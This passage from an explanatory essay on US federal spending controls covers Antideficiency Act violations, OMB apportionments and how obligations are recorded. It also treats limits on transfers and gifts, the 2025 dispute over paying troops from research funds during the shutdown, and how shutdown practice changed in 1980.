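The violation occurred when the bank made the commitment, though it had not paid out any of the loan by August 2024, when its chair signed the letter reporting the violation. GAO received the report in January 2025, more than five years after the board's vote. The bank took no disciplinary action because it found no knowing or willful intent. It now reviews all its apportionments every quarter, and the cover memo to the board for each proposed loan must include confirmation that OMB has apportioned the money. The memo requirement is probably the more useful change, because it gives that confirmation to the people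 who make the commitment.

The Agriculture Department's violation was smaller, at $951,406,711.10, but it lasted much longer. Fourteen of its accounts, including those of its chief information officer and its general counsel, took in receipts and reimbursements that OMB had to apportion before the department could use them. The department did not ask OMB to do so, and its yearly requests left out a footnote that had previously let it add such income without further action by OMB. As a result, none of the reimbursable receipts from fiscal 2018 to 2023 were apportioned, and by spending them the department exceeded what OMB had apportioned.

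OMB received the incomplete requests each year, but the omission was discovered only in fiscal 2024. The department then asked OMB to apportion the money for the rest of that year and separately asked it for authority to pay what the department already owed. The department held two finance officials responsible, but both had left, and it took no disciplinary action. It also concluded that its fund-control system needed improvement and enforcement, and it planned to re-establish one under section 1514 with OMB's approval.

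Neither agency reported running short of money or asking Congress for more. The huge sums measure how much the agencies committed without OMB's permission, not how much they overspent. A 2022 case is closer to the Act's original purpose. The Commodity Credit Corporation, which finances farm programs, paid $23.8 million more interest than OMB had apportioned because staff had not monitored interest rates closely. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2024), an accountant noticed the excess, the Agriculture Department suspended payments, and OMB approved a larger apportionment for the rest of the year.

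In each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, agencies sent GAO nine reports, two of them for exceeding an apportionment. These cases show that OMB's limit is useful only if the agency requests the right apportionment and someone checks it before signing.

### OMB as an outside enforcer

The 1905 law was weak because a department head could waive the department's own division of its money. Today OMB apportions the money, and an agency head cannot enlarge an apportionment, apart from small adjustments that OMB has approved in advance. But OMB works for the president, who may want an agency to spend more slowly than Congress intended, or on different things. The Act does not forbid an agency to spend too little, but it penalizes officials who break OMB's conditions. A law that Congress passed to control the executive therefore also strengthens the president's control over agencies.

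OpenOMB's *Agency Operations and Award Management*, which covers the National Science Foundation account of that name, includes a fiscal 2026 footnote that shows how this can work. OMB made money in the account unavailable until ten business days after the foundation submitted a detailed spending plan, with milestones and expected contracts. Until then, the foundation could pay only salaries and whatever else the law required. OMB said it needed to understand how the agency intended to use the money. That is a reasonable request from a budget office, but the footnote also gave OMB control over when the foundation could begin other work that Congress had already funded.

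OMB gained more control over timing in 2025. When Congress enacts a full-year appropriation, an agency may use up to 30 days' worth, or 8.22 percent of the year's money, for salaries and expenses, emergencies and legally required payments without waiting for OMB's specific approval. For the environment agency, that would be about $9.9 million. This automatic apportionment used to recur after the first 30 days, but OMB ended that in the 2025 circular. An agency whose apportionment is late can therefore run out of money it may lawfully commit, even though Congress has provided enough for the year.

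GAO can object to what OMB does but cannot bind it. Congress can also check OMB by making it publish its decisions.

### The dispute over publishing apportionments

In 2022 Congress ordered OMB to post each apportionment online within two business days of approving it, along with its footnotes and a written reason for each binding footnote. Congress made the requirement permanent the following year, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) recounts. OMB began posting in July 2022. On March 24, 2025, it took the site offline without notice and soon told Congress that it would stop publishing apportionments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Protect Democracy Project v. U.S. Office of Management and Budget*.

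Protect Democracy and another watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, sued in April. On July 21 Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered OMB to restore the site. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found "nothing unconstitutional about Congress requiring the Executive Branch to inform the public" of how it apportions public money. The government appealed and asked to keep the site offline during the appeal. On August 9 a panel of the appeals court unanimously refused and gave OMB until August 15 to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Court denies Office of Management and Budget (OMB)’s request for stay* (2025).

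Judge Henderson of the appeals court wrote that the Constitution gives Congress "plenary control over the public fisc", in an opinion quoted in The Hill's *Appeals court orders Trump administration restore public funding tracker*. But the panel had decided only whether to suspend Sullivan's order, and the appeal continued. In its own August 2025 circular, OMB tells agencies that the law requires it to post all approved apportionments.

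The appeal still had no date for oral argument in May 2026, when two Democratic members of Congress asked the court to uphold the order. In a passage from *Brief of United States Representative Rosa DeLauro and United States Senator Patty Murray* released by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, DeLauro and Murray (2026) argued that without the database, Congress could not effectively tell whether OMB was exceeding its authority while agencies were still spending. According to the California Attorney General's *What’s There to Hide?*, a coalition of states told the court that secrecy would also make it harder for them to identify unlawful funding decisions quickly.

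The argument for publishing apportionments is strong, because an apportionment is a binding decision that can expose officials to prosecution, and OMB has to post it only after approving it. Publication lets Congress and outside groups see any condition OMB attaches in time to challenge it, though it does not stop OMB from attaching one. By July 2026 the database again included new apportionments, such as one that OMB (2026) approved on July 24, the eighth for its account that fiscal year.

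## Counting commitments before they are made

To stay within an allotment, an official has to know how much of it the unit has already promised, which the cash balance does not show. Suppose the weather office with the $1 million appropriation signs ten contracts in October for $150,000 each, all payable in June. Until June it still has $1 million at the Treasury, although it has promised $1.5 million, and it can then pay only six suppliers in full. An official who counted promises would have stopped after the sixth contract, before the office owed a seventh supplier anything.

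Section 1501 of title 31, the recording statute, allows an agency to record an obligation only if it has documents to prove it, such as a written contract. GAO's *Corporation for National and Community Service* (2003) explains that Congress passed the statute because it had lacked accurate figures on obligations with which to judge what agencies would need. GAO reads the statute as also requiring an agency to record the full amount it has promised.

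### The steps from reservation to payment

Under the Department of Defense's *Standards for Recording and Reviewing Commitments and Obligations* (2023), the official who controls a unit's funds first signs a document that reserves the estimated cost of a purchase, which lowers the balance left for other purchases. Defense accountants call this reservation a "commitment", although it does not yet commit the government to anyone. Reservations are required for some appropriations and optional for others.

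Contracting staff may change the purchase while drafting the contract, so before the award a certifying official has to run an automated check that the reserved money is still available and still suits the purpose. The contracting officer's signature then creates the obligation.

The office that signed has five days to send the documents to the accounting office, which has another five to record the obligation. Even when everyone follows the rules, the ledger can overstate the remaining money for up to ten days. Recording happens after signing, so it cannot stop a purchase. An archived edition of the Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation* required staff to record an obligation promptly "whether funds are or are not available". This is sensible because the ledger is supposed to reveal violations, and rejecting excessive obligations would hide them.

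After delivery, a certifying officer in the agency approves a voucher, the document that requests payment. This is separate from certifying that funds are available. Section 3528 of title 31 makes the officer responsible for the facts on the voucher and the legality of the payment. If the payment is illegal or incorrect, the officer may have to repay the government personally. The Comptroller General can relieve an officer who could not reasonably have discovered the error. Relief is also possible if the agency incurred the obligation in good faith, the government received value, and no law specifically barred the payment. An officer with doubts can ask GAO for a decision before certifying.

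The Treasury makes payments for most civilian agencies, while the Defense Department has its own disbursing officers. Under section 3325, a disbursing officer may pay only on a certified voucher. The officer checks the voucher's form and arithmetic but generally relies on the certifying officer for the facts. A disbursing officer who pays without a valid certification is personally accountable. Afterwards, the agency's accountants compare their records with the Treasury's and investigate any differences.

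| Step | Who acts | Can this step stop the transaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the money | Official who controls the unit's funds | Yes |
| Certify that funds are available | Certifying official, with the contracting office | Yes |
| Sign the contract | Contracting officer | Yes, by refusing to sign |
| Record the obligation | Accounting office | No |
| Certify the payment | Certifying officer | Yes, but the government usually owes the money by then |
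| Pay | Treasury or Defense disbursing officer | Yes, mainly if the voucher is defective |
| Reconcile with the Treasury | Agency accountants | No |

The payment step is a weak barrier to overspending. The Inter-American Foundation, a small agency that funds development projects in Latin America and the Caribbean, had an agreement under which another agency would reimburse some of its costs. The foundation paid bills before processing the paperwork for that money. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2023 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2023), its account fell below zero ten times between December 2020 and May 2021, and the payments still went out. The foundation had no control for checking its cash balance and had never monitored it in real time.

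### Late and missing records

At the end of fiscal 2021, the Agriculture Department's records showed $690.71 left for a program that helps growers replace trees lost in disasters. The next year, the department discovered 34 contracts, averaging about $47,000 each, that county offices had signed in 2021 and never recorded. They totaled $1,611,818, which put the program $1,611,127 over its apportionment. The department held 19 technicians responsible for failing to record them. It could not charge the contracts to the new year's money just because it had discovered them late. The Congressional Research Service explains that an agency that forgot to record a contract can still record it against the expired appropriation, because it made the commitment while that money was current.

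The Army National Guard's overruns of $60 million in fiscal 2021 and $42 million in fiscal 2022 had a similar cause on a larger scale. The Guard relied on a computer system, developed after a fraud scandal over bonuses in California, to track the bonuses its state units promised to recruits and serving soldiers. Winkie (2023), in *Army National Guard's bonus backlog started with 2018 Pentagon fire*, reports that the fire destroyed nearly all of the system's servers and that the Guard told states to process payments by hand. Another crash in 2021 caused nearly a year of further delays. *Army National Guard Clearing Yearslong Backlog of Enlistment Bonus Payouts* (2025) reports that some states tracked bonuses with paper files and dry-erase boards.

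The states could still promise bonuses while the system was offline. If the Guard had stopped them until it could count the promises again, or given each state a fixed amount to promise, the crash would have slowed recruitment but would not necessarily have caused the Guard to exceed the cap.

The crashes also delayed payments. In January 2024 the Guard owed bonuses of up to $20,000 to about 56,000 soldiers, though some of them may have been ineligible. The Guard had promised more than Congress provided in two years, but because many payments were late, judging the bonus account by the cash leaving it would have made it look healthier than it was.

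GAO's *Department of Defense* (2014) had already criticized how the military counted bonuses. The Defense Department recorded each installment when it became payable, so signing an agreement added nothing to the count. GAO concluded that the department should record the whole bonus at signing, because the soldier could then make it payable by serving. The department objected that it could discharge soldiers before they earned later installments. GAO answered that the power to end an agreement does not remove the obligation, and that the department could reduce the recorded amount if a soldier left early.

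The Guard has since backed up the system's data at a second site and limited states' ability to create bonuses outside the system. Senior officials review promises and payments every month, according to GAO. In March 2024 the Guard paused re-enlistment bonuses for a week because of a budget shortfall, according to a letter from Rep. Dusty Johnson's office. The pause frustrated members of Congress who support recruiters, but it at least came before the Guard made more promises.

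The Board of Veterans' Appeals overspent its 2020 appropriation by $372,876 because the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which runs the payroll, paid three back-pay orders before the Department of Veterans Affairs had verified that funds were available. They were among four orders that had come from two employment tribunals and a department-wide settlement.

The board could not refuse to obey the orders, but it could have looked for other lawful funding first. It now sets aside $1 million at the end of each fiscal year for future back pay and keeps a list of pending cases that may draw on old appropriations. It will also estimate the cost to each year's appropriation and check that funds are available before the payroll service pays. The department's lawyers agreed to remind officials who sign settlements that they must know where the money will come from.

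### Promises with no maximum

An agency often cannot know what a promise will cost when it signs. GAO's definition of an obligation therefore includes a duty that another party's actions could turn into a debt. The amount the agency must record depends on who controls the final cost. If the other party controls it and the contract sets a maximum, the agency records the maximum and reduces it later if the cost is lower. If the contract sets no maximum, an agency with a fixed appropriation cannot lawfully sign unless Congress has specifically authorized the promise.

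The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, agreed in its office leases in New York, Washington and Chicago to indemnify its landlords without limit, meaning to reimburse them for certain losses. It also agreed to pay a share of their property taxes, with no cap on the amount. GAO's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2018) found that these clauses violated the Antideficiency Act because a fixed appropriation cannot cover an unlimited debt. The violation occurred when the agency signed the leases, whether or not a landlord ever made a claim.

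In Kansas City, the lease limited the agency's share of the building's operating costs to 5 percent of each year's base rent. GAO found this clause lawful as long as the agency had enough money to record the maximum. With about $5.3 million in rent over ten years, the maximum would be roughly $265,000.

The rule can leave the other party with the loss. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of Agent Orange, a defoliant that the military used in Vietnam, argued that the circumstances of their contracts implied a government promise to reimburse them for their settlements with veterans. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the Act would have barred a contracting officer from making such an open-ended promise. A supplier that wants this protection has to get it from Congress, which has, for example, allowed NASA to indemnify users of its space vehicles.

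Agencies once got around the problem by promising to cover a loss only from whatever money remained in the appropriation when the loss occurred. GAO accepted this in earlier decisions but rejected it in 2018. To record such a promise properly, an agency would have to reserve its entire appropriation for it, leaving nothing for its other work.

GAO also stopped allowing agencies to record less than the maximum. In 1995 it had let the Air Force record the $231.7 million target price of a cruise missile order, although the price could reach $261.9 million. Under the 2018 rule, the Air Force would have to record the extra $30.2 million and could not use it elsewhere until it knew the final price. The Department of Defense still follows something close to the older approach. Its 2023 rules treat possible price increases under certain contracts as reservations and let staff estimate them at less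 than the ceiling. GAO considers reservations useful but does not accept them as a substitute for recording the obligation.

### AmeriCorps and the cost of other people's choices

Members of AmeriCorps, a national service program, earn money to pay for college or repay student loans. In 2003, a full term of service earned up to $4,725, which a member had seven years to use. The Corporation for National and Community Service, the agency that ran the program, paid these awards from the National Service Trust. The Corporation gave grants to state commissions and nonprofit groups, and each grant let the recipient enroll a fixed number of members.

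The agency recorded an obligation only when it paid an award, often long after the member had enrolled. It forecast future costs from the behavior of past members, many of whom never finished their service or never claimed the money. The forecasts showed a surplus, so Congress took back $111 million in 2000 and 2001, and the agency requested no new money for the Trust for fiscal 2002. Agency staff routinely approved grantees' requests for extra members without checking whether the Trust could support them. The agency approved about 67,000 positions for 2002 while forecasting that fewer than 52,000 members would enroll.

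Enrollment then rose sharply, perhaps because the attacks of September 11, 2001 had made more people want to serve. In July 2002 a planning official told senior managers that enrollment had reached 56,500. The chief executive replied that the expected increase was a "VERY good thing". In August the official reported 60,000 and warned that the Trust badly needed more money. Only one recipient of the emails later reported connecting the enrollment figures with the Trust's finances. That person, a new employee, had expected managers to ignore any comment.

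The agency suspended enrollment in November 2002 and resumed it the following March, after Congress approved another $100 million. OMB put the shortfall at $64 million, according to the Corporation for National and Community Service Office of Inspector General's *The National Service Trust* (2003), which concluded that the violation had begun in 2000. Although nobody had planned it, this was a coercive deficiency much like those of the nineteenth century. The agency's audited accounts had not revealed the problem because they measured what it would probably pay rather than what it had promised.

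GAO's *Obligational Practices of the Corporation for National and Community* (2003) concluded that the agency incurred the obligation when it awarded the grant. Because the grantees then decided how many members to enroll, up to the number approved, the agency had to record the maximum. For a grant covering 50 full-time members at $4,725 each and 50 part-time members at half that amount, it would record $354,375. The agency pointed out that it could suspend enrollment before grantees filled all the positions. GAO replied that, by this reasoning, no contract that the government could cancel would count as an obligation.

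OMB accepted GAO's view of the timing but not of the amount, for which it thought a conservative estimate based on experience was enough. GAO objected that Congress had allowed some other programs to record estimates but had not given AmeriCorps that permission. Congress gave AmeriCorps permission in July 2003. The law, which appears in OpenJurist's *42 USC 12605*, requires the agency to record an estimate of an award's present value when it approves the position.

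GAO was probably right about the law as it stood, but Congress had good reason to change it. Recording the maximum would have set aside money for members who were never going to claim it. However, an estimate based on past members can be wrong when new members behave differently, as happened in 2002. A reserve can cover part of the error. In February 2022 AmeriCorps raised the Trust's reserve from $46 million to $200 million because its estimates were uncertain, according to OpenOMB's *National Service Trust*.

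### The SEC's leases

On July 28, 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) signed a ten-year lease for offices at Constitution Center in Washington. The SEC estimated that it would owe at least $371.7 million but recorded an obligation of $180,000, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011).

The lease covered 900,000 square feet. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the agency's growth projections justified only about 300,000, and that staff signed the contract five days after the chairman approved it. Recording the whole cost would have used nearly a third of a year's budget, which would probably have made somebody question the size of the building.

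The small entry followed the SEC's normal practice. In 1990 Congress let the SEC sign its own leases instead of going through the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property for much of the government. GSA has explicit legal authority to sign a lease for up to 20 years and record the rent one year at a time. In 1991 the SEC's lawyers concluded that the SEC could do the same, and it did so for two decades. GAO agreed that the SEC could sign long leases but found no law that let it record the rent one year at a time.

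The SEC (2012) reported to Congress that it still owed $810.2 million on 17 leases, equal to 68 percent of its 2011 budget. It decided that recording the full amount at once would damage its work too severely. It had paid the rent on all its expired leases out of annual appropriations, but each lease had committed future Congresses to pay rent that no earlier appropriation had covered.

The SEC responded by turning over new leases to the General Services Administration. This prevents the same violation, because that agency may lawfully record rent one year at a time. It does less to protect future budgets, since the government still owes rent that nobody has yet counted against a cap.

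An agency can avoid this by promising less. It can sign a one-year lease with options to extend, which binds the government for another year only if an official renews it in writing. For contracts of up to five years, civilian agencies can also record the first year's cost plus the estimated cost of ending the contract early, as GAO's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2016) explains. Landlords presumably charge more for this flexibility.

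### Counting the power to commit

In each of these cases, the people who could commit the money did not have to wait for a correct count.

| Case | Who could commit the money | Problem with the count | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army National Guard | Units in the states and territories | Missing while the system was offline | $102 million over two years |
| Board of Veterans' Appeals | Tribunals and officials who signed settlements | Late, because payment preceded the check | $372,876 |
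| AmeriCorps | Grantees, within the positions approved | Late, because the agency recorded awards when it paid them | $64 million shortfall |
| SEC | Leasing officials | Wrong, because it covered one year's rent at a time | $810.2 million still owed in 2011 |

Faster bookkeeping would have helped the Guard but not the SEC, which recorded the wrong amount on time. A more reliable remedy is to count the authority to commit money against the budget when granting it. The Defense Department does this with purchase cards, which let staff buy things without a separate contract. Before cardholders spend anything, the department must reserve at least the full amount that their limits allow for the period. If the limits hold, cardholders cannot together exceed the reserved amount, even if nobody records a purchase for weeks. The same method could work for AI agents that share an allowance.

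This approach leaves money idle when cardholders spend less than their limits. An agency can reduce the idle amount by lowering limits that staff rarely reach, but it then has to handle more requests for exceptions.

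## Blocking transfers, gifts and other ways around the ceiling

An agency can count every commitment correctly and still spend more than Congress intended if it can draw on money from outside the account. Suppose the weather office has committed its full $1 million for running expenses by July. It also has $3 million in a separate appropriation for buildings, it has earned $50,000 by selling data to farmers, and a shipping company has offered it a gift of $200,000. If the office could use all this money for running expenses, it could spend $4.25 million on them instead of $1 million.

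Federal law closes each of these routes unless Congress has passed a statute that opens it.

### Money in other accounts

The Purpose Statute, section 1301(a) of title 31, lets agencies apply appropriations "only to the objects for which the appropriations were made", unless another law provides otherwise. It descends from the 1809 law on the War and Navy departments. The statute bars the weather office from paying its electricity bill from the building account. Section 1532 bars the office from first moving the building money into the running-expenses account, unless Congress has specifically authorized such a transfer.

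Agencies have more freedom to reprogram money within one appropriation. GAO's *Purpose Availability of Amounts Appropriated for Homeland Defense Radar-Hawaii* (2026) explains that they can generally do so if the new use fits the appropriation, though Congress can restrict this, as it did for the Labor Department's grants. The weather office could shift $20,000 from travel to rain gauges because Congress gave it a single sum for both.

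When Congress allows transfers, it usually attaches conditions. *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military* (Kogan, 2025) describes the conditions on transfers of the Defense Department's fiscal 2025 money. The department could transfer at most $8 billion, and only between accounts funded by the same defense appropriations. Transferred money also took on the limits of the account that received it, including its expiry date.

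These rules apply to an agency's money but not to the things it buys. From fiscal 2018 to 2022, the Defense Department committed research money to a missile-defense radar for Hawaii. Funding then stopped, and in January 2024 the department began moving surplus parts to a facility that would modify them for a radar on Guam. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought the department should have notified Congress, as it must for a transfer. GAO disagreed because the Hawaii money had paid for work on the Hawaii radar, and Congress had provided other money for Guam. An agency can therefore reuse equipment to let one program benefit from another's budget without breaking either cap.

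### The necessary-expense test

Few appropriations list everything they can pay for. The weather office's appropriation for running expenses does not mention rain gauges, so someone has to decide whether it covers them. GAO uses a test with three parts, and an expense must pass all of them:

1. The expense has a reasonable, logical relationship to the purpose of the appropriation.
2. No law prohibits it.
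3. No other appropriation provides for it.

The table applies the test to four things the weather office might want to charge to running expenses.

| Expense | Related to the purpose? | Prohibited by law? | Covered by another appropriation? | Can running expenses pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a boat to reach a gauge on an island | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sponsoring a local football team | No | No | No | No |
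| A telephone in the director's home | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Repairing the headquarters roof | Yes | No | Yes, the building account | No |

The first part is the most lenient. GAO reads the appropriation together with the laws that set out the agency's work, then lets the agency judge what it needs. An expense fails only if its connection to the appropriation's purpose is so weak that it falls outside the agency's legitimate discretion.

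The third part does more to protect separate caps. If two appropriations could cover an expense, the agency must use the more specific one, and it cannot switch to the general one when the specific one runs out. If the building account is empty, work on the roof has to wait until Congress provides more money. The Congressional Research Service quotes the attorney general's 1906 explanation that when Congress provides a specific sum for something for a whole fiscal year, it presumably intends the agency to spend no more than that sum on it.

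Suppose the office has charged a $20,000 roof repair to running expenses. If the building account for that year still has $20,000 uncommitted, the office can correct its books by charging the repair there. Otherwise, the office has also violated the Antideficiency Act.

### Earnings and gifts

Section 3302 of title 31 requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deducting their costs. Nobody can then take it out without an appropriation. The weather office must therefore deposit the full $50,000 from the farmers, even if it spent $30,000 preparing the data, and its limit stays at $1 million. Asking the farmers to pay one of the office's suppliers directly would not help, because GAO generally treats money that an agency redirects as money the agency has received.

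Congress makes exceptions for some agencies by letting them spend the fees they collect. The Comptroller of the Currency, for example, runs the office on fees charged to the national banks it regulates. An agency with this power can raise its own spending by earning more, and an AI unit could do the same if it sold its services and kept the proceeds.

An agency also needs authority from Congress to keep a gift for its own use. Without that authority, the weather office would have to decline the shipping company's $200,000 or pass it to the Treasury. If agencies could keep gifts freely, a donor could pay for work that Congress had decided not to fund, and might expect favors in return. The Act's ban on voluntary services similarly stops agencies from using donated labor to get around the ceiling.

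### Park entrance fees in the 2018–19 shutdown

National parks may keep their entrance fees but may spend them only on uses that Congress has listed. In December 2018 the annual appropriation that normally paid for running the parks expired before Congress had enacted a new one. The parks stayed open, and rubbish piled up. In January 2019 the Interior Department began using the fees to pay for rubbish collection and other routine work.

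The department could argue that clearing rubbish benefits the visitors who pay the fees, which might satisfy the first part of the test. But the parks' operating appropriation normally paid for this work, so the expense failed the third part. The lapse had also left no money in that appropriation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that GAO found the department had used the fees to get around the lapse and had violated the Antideficiency Act.

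GAO added that it would consider future violations of this kind "knowing and willful", the standard for a criminal offense. On October 1, 2025, the first day of another shutdown, the department announced that it would again use recreation fees to keep parks open, according to *Potential violations of the Antideficiency Act* (2025). In this letter, the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward asked GAO to investigate.

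### How the Pentagon paid the troops in October 2025

When fiscal 2026 began on October 1, 2025, Congress had not funded the Defense Department. Congress provides military pay one year at a time, so the pay accounts had expired. The troops still had to report for duty, and federal law entitled them to be paid.

The department began the year with $382.4 billion in other funds that were uncommitted and had not expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). Congress had provided this money for purposes such as research, weapons and construction.

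Breaking Defense (2025) reported that on October 11 the department announced it had found about $8 billion of research and development money from the previous year and would use it for pay if the shutdown continued. On payday, October 15, President Trump signed a memorandum titled *Use of Available Department of War Funds for Military Pay and Allowances* (Trump, 2025). He ordered the department to pay the troops from any available money that Congress had provided for purposes with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to their pay, a phrase that matches the first part of GAO's test. He also told the department to try to adjust its accounts after the shutdown so that its planned work could continue.

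The department used about $6.5 billion of a roughly $10 billion pot, less than it had expected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Needs to Find New Funding for Troop Pay, GOP Lawmaker Says* (2025). The remainder could not cover a second payday. Bertuca (2025) reports in *White House raiding reconciliation funds and DOD weapons accounts to pay troops* that the White House planned to cover that payday with $5.3 billion: $2.5 billion from that summer's tax and spending law, $1.4 billion from weapons procurement and $1.4 billion from research. The two paydays together would cost about $11.8 billion.

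An heir to the Mellon fortune also gave $130 million toward the troops' pay. This was about 2 percent of what the department took from research for the first payday, so it made little difference, but it raises the question of whether the department had authority to accept the gift for that purpose. The department's general gift law, section 2601 of title 10, covers gifts for a school, hospital, museum or "other institution or organization" under its control. Reading those words to include military pay would remove most of the limit the list seems to set. Democracy Forward asked GAO to examine the gift along with the research money.

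### The administration's argument

OMB defended the payments in a five-page memo to Congress on October 17. It argued that the department had not made an unauthorized promise, because the law entitles troops to their pay even if Congress has not provided the money. In OMB's view, the only question was which money could be used to pay them.

OMB accepted that the pay accounts are normally the only source for military pay, and that an agency cannot use a general account where a specific one exists. But the pay accounts had lapsed, and OMB argued that they "no longer exist as a matter of law", so money from a more general account could take their place.

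This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because the 1906 explanation for the rule depends on Congress having chosen a sum for the year. Congress had chosen no sum for military pay in fiscal 2026, so the department was not exceeding one. Congress had also not decided that the troops should go unpaid. In Roll Call's *Trump’s military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending* (2025), a senior official said that Congress had always intended to keep the military fully funded.

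The administration also had to show that pay was related to research. The official said that research and testing need personnel. OMB added that troops who cannot meet their basic household needs cannot effectively use the technology that research produces. GAO usually leaves such judgments to the agency.

The official argued that the payments did not violate the Antideficiency Act because money was clearly available and only its purpose was in dispute. The president's role as commander in chief was meant to strengthen the case. According to Axios' *W.H. cites George Washington for Trump paying troops without Congress* (2025), OMB's memo listed 12 occasions when presidents had spent money for military or emergency purposes without Congress's prior approval. The list included George Washington's response to the Whiskey Rebellion in 1794 and John F. Kennedy's creation of the Peace Corps in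 1961.

### The critics' answer

Kogan, who advised OMB's director under President Biden, argues that the department violated both the Purpose Statute and the Antideficiency Act by using money Congress had provided for research to cover military pay, for which Congress had provided nothing in fiscal 2026.

A transfer would not have helped, because the department had no usable pay account to move the money into. The law let it move research money into the 2025 pay accounts, but the money would have taken on those accounts' expiry date and immediately become unusable. The 2026 pay accounts did not yet exist. The department therefore charged the pay directly to research. This avoided the limits on transfers but left the department relying entirely on the claim that pay was a proper research expense.

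Kogan also rejects the historical examples, most of which predate the Antideficiency Act. Of the four that came later, Congress approved three after the fact, which suggests that it thought the president had lacked authority. The fourth was the Peace Corps, for which Congress soon provided a separate appropriation.

Some conservative and libertarian budget experts agreed with him. In Axios' *Trump's shutdown funding workarounds are on shaky legal ground*, Jessica Riedl of the Manhattan Institute said the department had no authority to shift research money to cover pay, and Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute called the move "illegal, plain and simple". Mark Paoletta, OMB's general counsel, called it "perfectly legal and constitutional". The White House also kept a food aid program running during the shutdown by using transfer authority written into law, which experts in the same article thought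 was probably legal.

The Congressional Research Service, more cautious than either side, writes that OMB's reasoning about the lapsed accounts "appears novel" and that it is unclear whether any attorney general or comptroller general has endorsed it. It also points out that expired accounts still exist, because agencies can use them to settle old commitments.

The critics have the stronger case, mainly because OMB's theory produces odd results. If the pay accounts had run out of money in September, the department could not have used research money to supplement them without a lawful transfer. Under the theory, it could use the same research money for pay on October 1 without a transfer, because Congress had by then provided nothing for pay. Congress also chose to fund pay for one year and research for two. If two-year money can replace one-year money as soon as the one-year money expires,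 Congress loses much of the control it gains by setting the shorter period.

The park fee decision supports the same conclusion. The Interior Department also used other money because its usual appropriation had lapsed, and GAO did not accept the lapse as a reason. The claim about the Antideficiency Act is also weak. If research money could not lawfully pay the troops, the Defense Department had no current appropriation that could, and the Act forbids spending without one.

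The link between troops' pay and research is harder to judge because GAO gives agencies wide discretion. But almost everything the military buys is of little use without troops who can afford to live. If that connection is enough, the first part of the test would allow troops to be paid from nearly any defense account.

The White House also planned to take $2.5 billion for the second payday from the summer's tax and spending law, which conflicted with the administration's earlier explanation. Roll Call reported that the Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations had ruled out using that law for the first payday, two weeks earlier, because its defense money was available for five years.

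The department stayed within the total that Congress had given it, but the separate caps within that total did not hold. Kogan warns that a future president could use the same method to spend immigration enforcement money on disaster relief.

### What has happened since

Neither GAO nor a court appears to have ruled on the military pay by early December 2026. The lack of a GAO ruling does not imply approval, because GAO took almost 20 months to rule on the emergency money that the president partly designated in March 2025.

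A court may never decide the question, because someone would have to show that the payments harmed them. The troops had no reason to object. Kogan thinks a person who would definitely have received the research money might be able to sue, but someone who only might have received it would find it harder to sue.

Congress ended the 42-day shutdown on November 12, 2025, with a law that funded most of the Defense Department's work through January 30, 2026. The new money for pay did not by itself settle whether the October payments had been lawful. Axios' *Why Dems aren't fighting Trump's "illegal" shutdown workarounds* (2025) reports that Democrats called the payments illegal but were reluctant to fight them. Bloomberg Government's *Limited Pushback Gives Trump Path to Full Defense Budget Control* reports that the department did not promptly give Congress the legally required details of its accounting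 moves, and that Congress did not press for them.

Congress could have paid the troops lawfully by passing a short bill, as it did just before the 2013 shutdown. Kogan believes such a bill would have had overwhelming support in 2025, but the House had been in recess since September 19. The payments made a bill less urgent and, as Axios noted, removed a major source of pressure on the president to negotiate.

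The department's funding lapsed again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. The Department of Defense's *Guidance for Continuation of Operations During a Lapse of Appropriations* (2026) told troops that they would keep working but would not be paid until Congress appropriated money for their pay. That is the traditional position, and it is hard to reconcile with OMB's claim that other accounts become available when the pay accounts lapse. But the second lapse was so short that the department had little need to rely on that claim again.

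## Stopping work when the money runs out

If Congress has not passed a new appropriation by October 1, the weather office may not order a rain gauge and generally may not let its staff work. The government owes a day's pay to any employee who works with a supervisor's consent, so letting people work creates an obligation just as signing an order does. This is why much of the government closes during a lapse, the period between the expiry of one appropriation and the enactment of the next. Agencies did not follow this reasoning until the Act was 110 years old.

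### How agencies worked through lapses before 1980

Until 1980, agencies generally stayed open during a funding lapse but cut back their activity. OMB advised them to avoid hiring, grants, non-emergency travel and other inessential commitments, and employees kept coming to work, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO also stayed open when its own appropriation lapsed at the start of fiscal 1980. It told staff to limit themselves to essential daily work and said it did not believe Congress wanted it to close. When Congress later passed the appropriations, it generally approved the commitments agencies had made during the lapse.

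The Comptroller General rejected this practice on March 3, 1980. GAO's *Interpretation of a Section of U.S.C. in the Antideficiency Act* (1980) concludes that any supervisor, including an agency head, violates the Act by directing or permitting employees to work when Congress has not provided their pay. An agency head could comply only by suspending operations and telling staff to stay home. The Comptroller General did not think Congress wanted this. According to GAO's later summary, he noted that Congress had expressly approved agencies' earlier commitments in its recent temporary funding laws, but concluded that agencies had still broken the law by making them.

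Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti agreed in a Department of Justice (1980) opinion of April 25, but he doubted that Congress wanted agencies to carry on. He reasoned that Congress would not have needed to approve their commitments afterward if they had already had authority to make them. He also rejected an unwritten exception for salaries, because the Act was meant to let Congress decide how much to spend on each purpose. During a lapse, an agency could commit money only to close down in an orderly way or where a law authorized it.

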